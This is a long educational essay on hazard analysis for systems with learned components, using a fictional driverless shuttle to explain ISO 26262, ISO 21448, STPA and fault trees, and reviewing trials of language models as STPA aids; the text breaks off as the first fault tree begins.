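# Defining safe states and hazards for systems with machine-learning components

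## What hazard, loss and safe state mean

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems, such as aircraft, railways, medical devices, nuclear plants and cars, from injuring people, damaging property or polluting the environment. Before they can argue that a system is safe, they have to write down its hazards, which are the conditions that could end in harm, and its safe state, which is the condition it should hold or reach when something goes wrong.

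Hazards and safe states are harder to define in systems with machine-learning components. A training procedure fits a learned component's behaviour to examples, so nobody writes its rules. A camera detector trained on labelled photographs to recognise pedestrians can miss a person even when every part of it works as built. Much of the older vocabulary was developed to describe broken parts and doesn't describe that event well.

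### The example: a driverless shuttle

The example throughout is a fictional driverless shuttle, and all its figures are invented. It carries up to eight passengers, some of them standing, around a 3 km loop between a railway station and a hospital, at no more than 25 km/h. The loop runs along ordinary streets, passes a school, crosses a tram line and uses the road that ambulances take to the emergency entrance.

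A camera feeds a learned pedestrian detector. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, feeds a second detector that uses hand-written rules to group the returns into obstacles. A planner combines the two outputs and commands steering, drive and brakes. If the planner or a detector reports a problem, a separate fallback function stops the shuttle. At 25 km/h (6.9 m/s), with half a second to react and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the shuttle travels 3.5 m before it brakes and 8.0 m while braking, so it needs about 11.5 m to stop.

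The shuttle can hurt or hinder its passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, the drivers behind it, tram passengers, and patients whose ambulance needs the road.

### Harm, loss, risk and safety

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of harm from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety wording for people who draft standards. That definition covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, limits harm to physical injury or damage to people's health, according to *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of its terms.

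Loss covers more than injury. Leveson and Thomas (2018) define it as any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, which can include a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a ruined reputation. Their handbook describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. A shuttle that never leaves the station avoids every listed loss if the hospital lists only injury, but not if the list also includes "patients do not reach their appointments".

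Risk combines how probable harm is with how severe it would be. Guide 51 leaves open how to combine them. Peter Ladkin's chapter *Definitions and Terminology* is stricter and goes back to Abraham de Moivre's definition of 1711, on which risk is the expected value of harm. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and severity *s*ᵢ, then

R = Σ *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ

Ladkin cautions that risk may be a list of values rather than a single number, because deaths, injuries and repair bills need not share a unit. Ladkin also cautions that an average can mislead where rare, extreme events dominate.

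Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk in ISO 26262, and of unacceptable risk in IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 descends. Neither definition requires zero risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that in everyday language and some legal usage, "safe" tends to mean free of all risk, and that a regulation using the word this way could keep automated vehicles off the road altogether, because developers cannot foresee every situation and an extremely cautious vehicle would not be useful. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by what society finds morally acceptable in the context, which is hard to quantify. Under the more concrete UN and EU type-approval rules that Nolte and colleagues review, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

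A safe state is a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, whether or not it still performs its function. By this definition, the shuttle is in a safe state when it is driving normally along a clear street, but probably not when it is stopped on the tram line. Standards and researchers offer competing definitions, which a later section compares.

### From cause to harm

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures in a system. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part or the whole system fail. An error is a difference between a value the system computes or observes and the true or specified value. A failure is the temporary or permanent end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. A cracked solder joint in the shuttle's camera is a fault, the black image is an error, and the loss of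 pedestrian detection is a failure.

Harm can also begin without a fault. ISO 21448, a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), describes how. Suppose the triggering condition is a low winter sun behind a zebra crossing. It activates a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability. In this case, the camera detector is weak on backlit figures. It misses a woman in a dark coat stepping off the kerb, and the lidar rules merge her with the bollard beside her. The planner therefore has no pedestrian to brake for and holds 25 km/h, which is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. This would cause no harm on an empty street, but with the woman 10 m ahead, inside the stopping distance, the behaviour and the situation together make a hazardous event. The event leads to harm unless she jumps back.

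Nolte and colleagues read the probability of harm off the same sequence: how often the source of the hazard shows itself, how long the system operates where someone could come to harm, and how likely it is that somebody regains control of the event. With invented figures, let the shuttle meet 40 pedestrians an hour near its path. The camera detector misses one in 1,000, the lidar detector misses one in 100 of those, and nine out of ten people whom both detectors miss get out of the way:

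40 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.00004 collisions per hour

That is one in 25,000 operating hours. The 1/100 has to be the lidar's miss rate among people the camera has already missed. Its miss rate over all pedestrians could be used instead only if the two detectors' errors were independent.

The last factor can greatly affect the rating. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) analysed a driverless vehicle that follows roadworks along German motorway hard shoulders at up to 12 km/h. ISO 26262 has four integrity levels, A to D, which set how rigorously a safety requirement must be met. The team assigned ordinary quality management, rather than any of these levels, to the detection of obstacles in the vehicle's path, because the people involved can generally control the situation at such a speed. That judgement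 would hardly apply to a shuttle that drives twice as fast past a school and a hospital.

"Chain" is a convenient word for all this, though Ladkin objects to it. The sun, the dark coat, the bollard and the speed were each necessary for the collision, but none caused the next, so they form a network.

### Four definitions of hazard

Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", without restricting the cause. Stolte and colleagues find IEC 61508 consistent with this definition. ISO 26262 includes only hazards caused by the malfunctioning behaviour of the system under analysis. According to a note in the standard, reproduced in the *ISO 26262 용어* glossary, this definition applies only within the ISO 26262 series and the general definition is broader. ISO 21448 uses the same wording as ISO 26262 but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so it also covers hazards caused by a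 system that works as designed but not well enough.

In STPA, Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, rather than as a source of harm. A hazard must belong to the system as a whole, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. It must also be a state that the designers want to prevent.

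That last requirement answers an objection that Ladkin raises against such definitions. Taken literally, they make the routine flight of an airliner a hazard, because the aircraft could meet a violent storm. Leveson and Thomas exclude "aircraft in flight" because no one would build aircraft to prevent flight. This answer works, but it requires a judgement about which states belong to normal service. For example, a shuttle moving among pedestrians is in normal service, but a shuttle moving towards a pedestrian who is closer than its stopping distance is in a hazardous state. Ladkin prefers to define a hazard as anything that substantially raises risk without making an accident certain, so the judgement is then about what counts as "substantially".

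Now take the woman at the crossing, whom both detectors missed with no fault anywhere in the shuttle.

| Definition | What makes something a hazard | Is the missed pedestrian on record? |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | A system state that leads to a loss in a worst-case environment | Yes, as a shuttle too close to a person to stop; the cause is irrelevant at this stage |
| IEC 61508, with Guide 51 | A potential source of harm | Yes; the definition sets no condition on the cause |
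| ISO 26262 | A potential source of harm that malfunctioning behaviour causes | Not on the usual reading, since nothing malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | A potential source of harm that hazardous vehicle behaviour causes | Yes, together with the low sun and the detector's weakness |

A team that uses only ISO 26262 would probably still list "shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian" as a hazard, with a dead camera or a software bug as the cause. Its analysis would omit the case where a detector with no fault misses the pedestrian, along with any requirements or tests that follow from that case.

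Some engineers would dispute the "no" in the table. Stolte and colleagues, working with the 2011 edition, read malfunctioning behaviour as including unintended behaviour as well as failures, and concluded that the definition suits automated driving as it stands. On that reading, the shuttle's behaviour would count as malfunctioning, since surely nobody intended it to drive at the woman. One reason not to rely on this reading is that the 2018 edition explicitly tied failure to faults and dropped an earlier note that named incorrect specification as a source of failure. Another is that ISO 21448 defines intended behaviour as what the developer regards as nominal *given the limitations of the technology*. If the developer knows that the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a miss arguably falls within the intended behaviour. ISO allows that functional insufficiencies could be read as a type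 of systematic fault, yet it gives them a separate standard, names machine learning among the reasons, and describes the two standards as complementary. It seems unwise to use ISO 26262 without ISO 21448 for a vehicle like the shuttle.

### Safety is not reliability

Reliability is the degree to which a system or component meets its specification, and engineers often express it as the average time between failures. A system with reliable components can still be unsafe, although reliability is easy to mistake for safety. Leveson and Thomas describe how NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost although none of its components had failed. The software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software treated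 the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 m above the surface.

The textbook chapter *Safety* uses Leveson's example of a pressure tank of flammable gas to show that a less reliable system can be safer. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls and a relief valve is safer because the valve lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous.

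The chapter applies the lesson to machine learning. Accuracy and robustness, the qualities that developers of learned models most often pursue in the name of safety, are measures of reliability. A model *f* is robust around an input *x* if every input *x*′ within a small distance ε gives the same output:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

The condition does not require the output to be correct. A detector satisfies it even if it misses the woman in the dark coat in the original image and in every slightly altered version.

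### What a learned component changes

Engineers can write down what the shuttle's speed controller should output for every input. They have no rule that separates all images with a pedestrian from all images without one, so they have to use examples to specify what the camera detector should do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that the data specify what correct functioning is, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the component interpolates sensibly. ISO 21448 distinguishes a gap in the specification from a limit of capability, but if the training set has few backlit pedestrians, the detector's weakness on them is arguably both.

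What engineers can state is an error rate, and an error rate belongs to a particular mix of cases. Training tends to trade mistakes on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 100 of 100,000 pedestrians in a test, or 0.1%. Only 400 of the 100,000 use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 40 of them, one in ten. On the hospital road 5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs. The miss rate there is

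0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.06% ≈ 0.56%

The same detector now misses people more than five times as often, and the estimated collision rate rises from one in 25,000 hours to one in about 4,500. The National Academies report uses the term "distribution shift" for such a mismatch between training data and the world, and gives the example of a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one with different patients.

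The component's behaviour also depends on incidental details of its training data. The same report mentions a classifier for bears and dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. New training data can remove one such dependence and introduce another, so a hazard analysis applies to one trained version of the detector and needs review for each new version. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends including a data scientist in the analysis, because the other participants may not know how such components go wrong.

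A safety claim for an automated system applies within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which the system is designed to operate. The shuttle's ODD is the 3 km loop in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at speeds up to 25 km/h.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The shuttle's safety case would have to break that claim into smaller ones, such as "the shuttle stops for pedestrians at the hospital crossing", and support each one with tests and analyses.

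## Listing the hazards and tracing their causes with STPA

A claim such as "the shuttle stops for pedestrians at the hospital crossing" addresses one danger among several. To find out which claims a safety case needs, the developers must first list the shuttle's hazards and work out how each could arise. STPA covers both tasks. Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook divides it into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios.

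A team can do the first step before designing the shuttle. Later steps tend to expose gaps in earlier ones, and analysts are supposed to go back and fill them.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The team asks everyone with a stake in the shuttle what they value and turns each answer into a loss. For this fictional service, the list might be:

- L-1: People inside or outside the shuttle die or suffer injury.
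- L-2: The shuttle or other property suffers damage.
- L-3: An emergency patient reaches treatment too late.
- L-4: Passengers do not reach the hospital or the station.

Losses may depend on things outside the designers' control, such as whether a pedestrian jumps out of the way in time, but hazards must not. Leveson and Thomas therefore advise drawing the system boundary around the parts that the designers can at least partly control. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the engineers cannot control the wind and may not be able to control where the nearest city is, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the escape is the hazard. The shuttle's boundary includes the vehicle, its software and the staff who run it, but excludes pedestrians, trams and the weather.

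The three criteria for a hazard are, in short, that it is a state of the whole system, leads to a loss in some worst-case environment and is something the designers want to prevent. The handbook also has a formula for writing one down:

Hazard = system & unsafe condition & link to losses

Two hazards matter most in this example:

- H-1: The shuttle does not keep its stopping distance from people or objects in its path (L-1, L-2).
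- H-2: The shuttle stands where it blocks emergency access or exposes its occupants to traffic (L-1, L-2, L-3).

A shuttle stopped on the tram line is in the state that H-2 describes even during a tram strike, when it may hurt nobody, because the designers cannot control when the trams run again.

H-1 includes the words "in its path" because of the third criterion. Without them, the shuttle would be in a hazardous state whenever it passed close to someone on the pavement, which it has to do all day. The current wording lets it do its job without ever entering H-1, because its stopping distance shrinks as it slows down. At 5 km/h that distance is about 1 m, so the shuttle can creep towards a person who is slow to clear the road.

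Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards once a list has more than about seven to ten. A longer list is hard to review and makes omissions harder to notice. The team can divide a broad hazard into sub-hazards later.

To get a safety constraint, the team inverts the unsafe condition:

- SC-1: The shuttle must keep at least its stopping distance from people and objects in its path (H-1).
- SC-2: The shuttle must not stand where it blocks emergency access or exposes its occupants to traffic (H-2).

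Constraints can also state what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway:

- SC-3: If the shuttle comes closer to a person or object than its stopping distance, it must detect this and reduce the harm (H-1).
- SC-4: If the shuttle stands in a place that SC-2 rules out, the staff must find out and clear it away within a set time (H-2).

None of these constraints mentions a lidar or an emergency brake, because prescribing a solution this early can lead designers to overlook a better one. SC-1 and SC-2 can already conflict, though. A shuttle that stops at the slightest uncertainty does well on SC-1 but violates SC-2 if it stops on the tram line.

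### The control structure

The second step is to diagram who or what controls what, using feedback loops as the basic unit. In each loop, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback about the result. It chooses commands with a control algorithm, which for a person would be a procedure or a habit of judgement. The algorithm uses a process model, the controller's internal representation of the process and its surroundings. If the process model is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even when it follows its algorithm perfectly.

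Controllers with more authority go higher in the drawing, commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The drawing shows functions, not wiring. A command arrow means only that there is a way to send a command, not that the command will always arrive or that the receiver will obey it.

In the shuttle's control structure, the steering, drive and brakes are at the bottom and the planner is above them. The fallback function has its own line to the brakes. The camera detector is part of the feedback path to the planner rather than a controller, because it issues no commands. Analysts usually leave sensors out until the fourth step, so the learned component may not appear in the first version of the drawing. It would appear if the developers replaced the planner with a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking commands. The learned component would then be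 the controller, and analysts could not simply inspect it to find its process model.

Next, the team gives each controller responsibilities, works out what its process model must contain to meet them, and derives the feedback from that.

| Controller | Responsibility | What its process model must contain | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Keep the stopping distance (SC-1) | Positions and movements of people and objects; the shuttle's speed | Both detectors; wheel speed |
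| Fallback function | Stop the shuttle when the planner or a detector is unreliable (SC-1) | Whether the planner and the detectors are working properly | Problem reports from the planner and the detectors |
| None | Clear the shuttle off the tram line or the ambulance road (SC-4) | Where the shuttle stands; whether the way ahead is clear | None |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can be enough to reveal a hidden flaw, and the table shows two. One is that the fallback function can stop the shuttle, but no controller can get it moving again. Suppose the team adds a control-room operator who sees the shuttle's position and camera images and can order it to move on.

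The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the fallback function depends on reports from the components it is supposed to back up. If a detector misses a pedestrian without having a fault, it reports no problem, so the fallback function's process model still lists it as working.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each command in turn and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways. The controller may fail to give the command when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The last of these applies only to commands that have a duration.

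| Kind | Planner: brake | Fallback function: stop |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The planner does not brake when a person is in the path at the stopping distance (H-1) | UCA-7: The fallback function does not stop the shuttle when the planner is missing people in the path (H-1) |
| Given | UCA-2: The planner brakes to a standstill on the tram line when the path ahead is clear (H-2) | UCA-8: The fallback function stops the shuttle across the ambulance entrance (H-2) |
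| | UCA-3: The planner brakes at full force on a clear road while passengers are standing (no hazard yet) | |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-4: The planner brakes more than 0.5 s after a person steps into the path 11.5 m ahead (H-1) | UCA-9: The fallback function stops the shuttle only after a person is already inside the stopping distance (H-1) |
| Wrong duration | UCA-5: The planner releases the brake before the person has left the path (H-1) | Not applicable: "stop" is a single command, and the operator's order to move on ends the standstill |
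| | UCA-6: The planner keeps the brake on after the person has left the path, while the shuttle is on the tram line (H-2) | |

Each entry has five parts: the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. UCA-3 has no link to a hazard. Braking hard for no reason could throw a standing passenger to the floor, but neither H-1 nor H-2 covers that. Leveson and Thomas treat an important unsafe control action without a hazard as a sign that the hazard list is incomplete. So the team goes back to the first step and adds H-3: the shuttle changes speed too sharply for standing passengers to keep their footing (L-1).

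Analysts most often go wrong in the context. "The planner does not brake, resulting in a collision" gives a result instead of the context, and "the planner does not brake when the detector misclassifies a pedestrian" gives a cause. The context should be the true state of the world, in this case that a person is in the path. This matters because the team inverts the entries to get constraints on the controllers. UCA-1 becomes "the planner must brake when a person is in the path at the stopping distance", which a designer can work towards. The version that gives a cause would become "the planner must brake when the detector misclassifies a pedestrian", but the planner cannot detect when that happens.

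The lidar does not justify leaving out UCA-1 either, even though it catches most of the people the camera misses. STPA is a worst-case method, and the lidar may fail. For the same reason, STPA does not consider how probable each entry is. Leveson reports that teams on real projects often dismissed hazards early on as extremely unlikely, but STPA later revealed plausible ways for them to occur. Without probabilities, the table does not distinguish a daily nuisance from a once-in-a-century event. A team can rank entries by the losses they lead to, but it needs another method to rank them by frequency.

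The handbook describes the four categories as "provably complete", but a complete set of categories does not ensure that the team has thought of every context. Someone who has never seen an ambulance arrive at the hospital could fill in every row of the table and still miss UCA-8.

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts identify what could cause the unsafe control actions and what could keep a correct command from having its effect. For example, wet leaves on the road could keep a correct braking command from stopping the shuttle in time. If they halve its deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles from 8 m to 16 m, and the shuttle might hit a person whom both detectors registered promptly.

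A controller can issue an unsafe command for four reasons: it breaks down, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller sends it a harmful command, or its process model is wrong. The process model can be wrong because feedback is incorrect, late or absent, or because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback. A learned detector usually enters the analysis as a source of incorrect feedback. The analyst starts from the true state, asks what information reached the controller, and then asks why the controller received that information.

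*Scenario 1, for UCA-1.* A man in a wheelchair comes out from behind a delivery van and crosses the hospital road. The camera detector does not report him, because its training images contain few wheelchair users and almost none partly hidden by a vehicle. The lidar rules merge his outline with the van's. The planner's process model therefore contains a van at the kerb and a clear path, so the planner holds 25 km/h (H-1). Neither detector has a fault to report, so the fallback function does nothing.

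*Scenario 2, for UCA-2.* A tram shelter carries a life-size poster of a runner. As the shuttle crosses the tram line, the camera detector reports a pedestrian ahead, because its training images show real people in every setting but hardly any posters or other pictures of people. The lidar detector reports nothing in the path. The planner brakes if either detector reports a person, so it stops the shuttle on the rails and keeps it there, because the poster doesn't move (H-2).

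The planner brakes when either detector reports something. This makes a miss less likely, because both detectors have to fail together, but it also means one false report is enough to stop the shuttle. If the team required both detectors to agree, Scenario 2 would disappear and Scenario 1 would become far more common.

Both scenarios also suggest why the detector was wrong. The handbook gives an example that ends with a missing signal and notes that the scenario is unfinished until the analyst explains why the signal was missing. With hand-written rules, the analyst can often trace the explanation to a particular rule, but with a learned detector it tends to lead back to the training data and is a hypothesis. The detector may have missed the wheelchair user because half-hidden wheelchair users were scarce in the training data, or because it depends on seeing legs. The team can find out by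 testing the detector on images that vary one of these factors at a time, so a finished scenario also serves as a test plan.

The most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure" or "low sun", instead of scenarios. In Scenario 1, the gap in the training data would have caused no harm if the lidar rules had separated the man from the van. The handbook prescribes a fixed form for hazards and unsafe control actions but leaves scenarios largely to the analyst. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios too, partly because newcomers get stuck here and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

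### Why misclassification is a cause and not a hazard

Misclassification does not belong on the hazard list because, like "brake failure", it describes one component and not the shuttle as a whole. A team working on a learned detector can easily list it by mistake because they think about misclassification so often.

Many misclassifications are harmless, and some hazards have other causes. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the shuttle still brakes. Even most outright misses are harmless. In the earlier invented figures, the camera detector misses someone once every 25 hours, but both detectors miss the same person only once every 2,500 hours. The wet leaves, however, cause H-1 without any misclassification.

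Treating a detector error as the hazard also narrows the search for remedies. If the hazard is "the detector misclassifies a pedestrian", the safety constraint becomes "the detector must not misclassify pedestrians". No learned detector can satisfy that, so engineers can only keep training it. SC-1 also allows remedies that don't make the detector more accurate. The shuttle could slow to 15 km/h on the hospital road, which cuts its stopping distance from 11.5 m to 5 m, or the hospital could stop vans from parking beside the crossing.

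Experienced analysts also mistake causes for hazards. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces part of an STPA that human experts had published for an automatic emergency brake. The two hazards it lists are a missing, faulty or misused brake and an inadequate, inaccurate, delayed or missing sensor signal. By the handbook's criteria, both are causes. The hazard they could lead to is presumably that the car gets too close to something to stop, which neither entry mentions.

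There is, however, a serious argument for treating a wrong output as a hazard when information is all a product produces. Developers of software that marks suspected tumours on scans control what appears on the screen but not what the radiologist does next, and the handbook advises drawing the system boundary where control ends. With that boundary, "the software presents a scan with a visible tumour as clear" meets all three criteria for a hazard because it is a state of the whole system, it leads to a loss if the radiologist relies on it, and the developers want to prevent it. Leveson and Thomas themselves list "satellite is unable to collect scientific data" as a hazard, since collecting data is the satellite's purpose.

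Faulty information from a learned system can be a defensible hazard if the information is what the system delivers and the analyst's organisation has no control over its use. For example, a company that sells pedestrian detectors to many vehicle makers could list the hazard "the detector reports a clear path when a person is in it". "Misclassification" alone would be too vague, because it also covers less important errors, such as labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian.

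The supplier does not know how fast the vehicle will go, whether it has a lidar or what the planner does with a doubtful report, so an analysis within the narrow boundary cannot find remedies there. Somebody still has to analyse the vehicle, and in that analysis the supplier's hazard becomes one cause of H-1. The shuttle's developers control the speed, the planner and the brakes as well as the detector, so they have no good reason to draw the boundary around the detector alone.

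### Language models as aids to STPA

STPA produces a lot of text. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Engineers have turned to language models for help. Thomas (2024) reports in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* that he had heard of teams using ChatGPT this way on safety-critical systems but could find no careful study of its strengths and limits. Several trials now exist, though they differ considerably in what they measure.

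Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to analyze the emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand, and compared the results with analyses by human experts. When they gave it one brief instruction and no further guidance, it found some new unsafe control actions but missed some of the experts'. When people led it through the steps, it found everything in the experts' analysis and more, and it did best when they also examined and questioned each answer. They concluded that ChatGPT was inadequate without human intervention.

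The success with human help is less impressive than it sounds, at least for the emergency brake. The experts' analysis of that system is the one that lists two causes as hazards, and it gives no context for some of its unsafe control actions, so it is a weak standard for comparison.

Qi and colleagues also tested how the wording of the prompt affected the answers for 38 control actions from the electricity system. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over a plain question. But it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action than a general prompt that assigned a role and a task. The higher share may not be worth the lost answers in hazard analysis, because a reviewer can delete a wrong entry but may never notice a missing one.

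Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of losses and hazards and a picture of the control structure for the handbook's aircraft wheel brake example. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 scenarios as correct and useful. In two earlier trials that the paper cites, about half of the output or less was correct.

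The count of 49 useful scenarios may be too high. The list of hazards included several from the handbook that belong to other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and 22 of the scenarios concern these hazards. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting data. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these entries by saying that a scenario may link to a hazard without any unsafe control action. That is true, but it's hard to see how a satellite scenario helps anyone who is designing wheel brakes. Excluding the 22 leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50. Some of the others add little to the hazard itself, such as "structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity".

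The unsafe control actions did not have this problem, probably because each had to start from a command in the drawing. The same group also tested whether the model could link hazards to losses, using 75 pairs from five systems. The model found every link in the handbook and proposed some extra ones. The handbook seems to have overlooked at least one of these, the link between the exposure of a non-patient to radiation and the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient".

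If the drawing matters so much, an error in it is costly. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, had four language models pick out the sensors, controllers and actuators in 100 patents. With a single query, the models found 65.6% of them on average. When Chen and Fleming combined the answers to four differently worded queries, the figure rose to 92.1%. If the queries had missed components independently of one another, all four together would have missed

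0.344⁴ ≈ 1.4%

and not 7.9%. Some components are evidently hard to find however one asks, just as some pedestrians are hard for both of the shuttle's detectors. Each controller that the models overlook takes all its unsafe control actions with it.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, leave fewer decisions to the model. Once the model has proposed the controllers and their commands, ordinary code creates four blank entries for every command, one for each kind of error. The model must fill each blank with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, so it cannot skip a category unnoticed. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing controller for drones. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Repeat runs with the same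 model mostly gave similar totals. The fourfold difference between models suggests that the result depends heavily on which model a team chooses, but the totals don't show how many of the 183 were useful.

In eight cases a model's reply broke off halfway, and the tool recorded the entry as "not applicable". The tool logged these cases, but a reader who saw only the finished table could mistake a technical failure for a safety judgement. Leveson and Thomas already advise reviewers to check every "not applicable", and the advice matters more when a program fills in the table.

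Tetteh and colleagues also used the tool to analyse itself. This test comes closest to the shuttle's problem of analysing a system with a learned component. They looked for eight safeguards in the results, such as logging every call to the model and fixing the model's version. A pair of stronger models produced all eight, and a weaker pair produced three. They scored the results by keyword search, which shows that the topics came up but not that the analysis was sound.

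Model makers have since replaced most of the models in these trials, so the percentages may be out of date, but the trials still give some guidance on how to divide the work. People should write the losses and hazards and check the control structure, because mistakes there carry into every later step. A language model can then propose unsafe control actions and scenarios, preferably after the engineers have made their own list, so that its suggestions add to their thinking rather than replace it. None of the trials measured how many real dangers both the people and the model had missed.

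### How to recognise a poor hazard list

Component names in a hazard's wording are a sign of a defect, as are words such as "unsafe", "unintended" or "accidental", which assume what the hazard is supposed to define. Here is a plausible first attempt at a hazard list for the shuttle.

| Entry | What is wrong with it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misclassifies a pedestrian | It describes a component | In a loss scenario for H-1 |
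| Brakes fail | It describes a component | In a loss scenario for H-1 |
| Low sun | The designers cannot control it | In a loss scenario, as a condition |
| Shuttle drives near pedestrians | It is normal service | Nowhere; H-1 covers the dangerous part |
| Shuttle behaves unsafely near the school | It does not define "unsafely" | In H-1, after rewording |
| Shuttle hits a cyclist | It is a loss | In L-1 |

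Every item on the list traces to H-1 and none to H-2, so the list is less thorough than it looks. Its writers may have left out H-2 because they were thinking about what the detector might miss, not where the shuttle might end up.

A quick way to find causes listed as hazards is to imagine a human driver in place of the learned detector. "The shuttle does not keep its stopping distance" would keep its meaning, but "The detector misclassifies a pedestrian" would no longer apply, even though the shuttle could still run someone over.

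The software tool by Tetteh and colleagues rejects constraints with vague terms such as "adequate" or "timely", because nobody can test such constraints. It cannot catch a missing hazard this way, since there is no text to check. To find missing hazards, a reviewer has to work backwards from the losses and ask how each could occur without any of the listed hazards.

The shuttle's own list fails this check because none of H-1, H-2 and H-3 is linked to L-4, the loss in which passengers do not reach the hospital or the station. A shuttle that stayed in its depot all day would satisfy every constraint so far and be useless. The team therefore needs H-4: the shuttle does not run while the hospital's clinics are open (L-4). Without H-4, an engineer could make the shuttle stop in every doubtful case, and the analysis would give no reason not to.

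## Building a fault tree that contains a learned component

STPA lists ways in which the shuttle could come too close to a pedestrian, but it does not show how often this would happen or which causes contribute most. Engineers often use fault tree analysis for that. They name one undesired event, work backwards to the combinations of simpler events that would cause it, and calculate its probability from the probabilities of those simpler events. If the system contains a learned component, the calculated probability can easily be ten or fifty times too low.

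### Choosing the top event

Engineers call the undesired event at the top of a fault tree the top event. Each event in the tree either happens or does not, so to choose a top event, the team has to define an unsafe state as a statement that is either true or false.

H-1, in which the shuttle does not keep its stopping distance from people or objects in its path, almost has this form already. The gap to a pedestrian can take any value, but it is either shorter than the stopping distance or not. What H-1 lacks is a "when". NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) asks analysts to state precisely what the fault is and under which conditions it occurs. The shuttle's team could write:

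*A pedestrian enters the shuttle's path more than 11.5 m ahead, and the gap later becomes shorter than the stopping distance.*

If this statement is false, the shuttle has satisfied SC-1 for that pedestrian. The wording leaves out a child who runs into the road 6 m ahead. Even perfect detectors could not prevent H-1 in that case, so it needs its own tree, and the main remedy would be a lower speed. The yes-or-no form also hides severity, because a gap 10 cm too short counts the same as one 10 m too short.

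Changing the top event can reverse the logic of the tree. NASA's handbook illustrates this with a water pipe that has two valves in a row. If the undesired event is that no water arrives, a dry source or a blockage at either valve is enough to cause it. If the undesired event is that water arrives when it should not, the source must supply water and both valves must let it through.

Both of the shuttle's detectors must miss a pedestrian to cause H-1, but a single false report from either can cause H-2. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) analyzes this trade-off for a learned classifier and a second component that triggers the brakes when an input looks unlike the training data. In the fault tree, the second component makes missed braking less likely, because both parts now have to fail, and needless braking more likely, because either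 part can cause it. A team that draws only the tree for H-1 will see that extra detectors reduce missed braking but not that they increase needless braking.

### Gates, cut sets and the calculation

Below the top event, the analyst asks for its immediate causes and connects them with gates. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. An AND gate means that all of them must occur. The analyst repeats this for each event until reaching basic events, which need no further breakdown or for which data exist. For the shuttle, a simple tree looks like this:

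- **Top event:** the gap becomes shorter than the stopping distance (OR)
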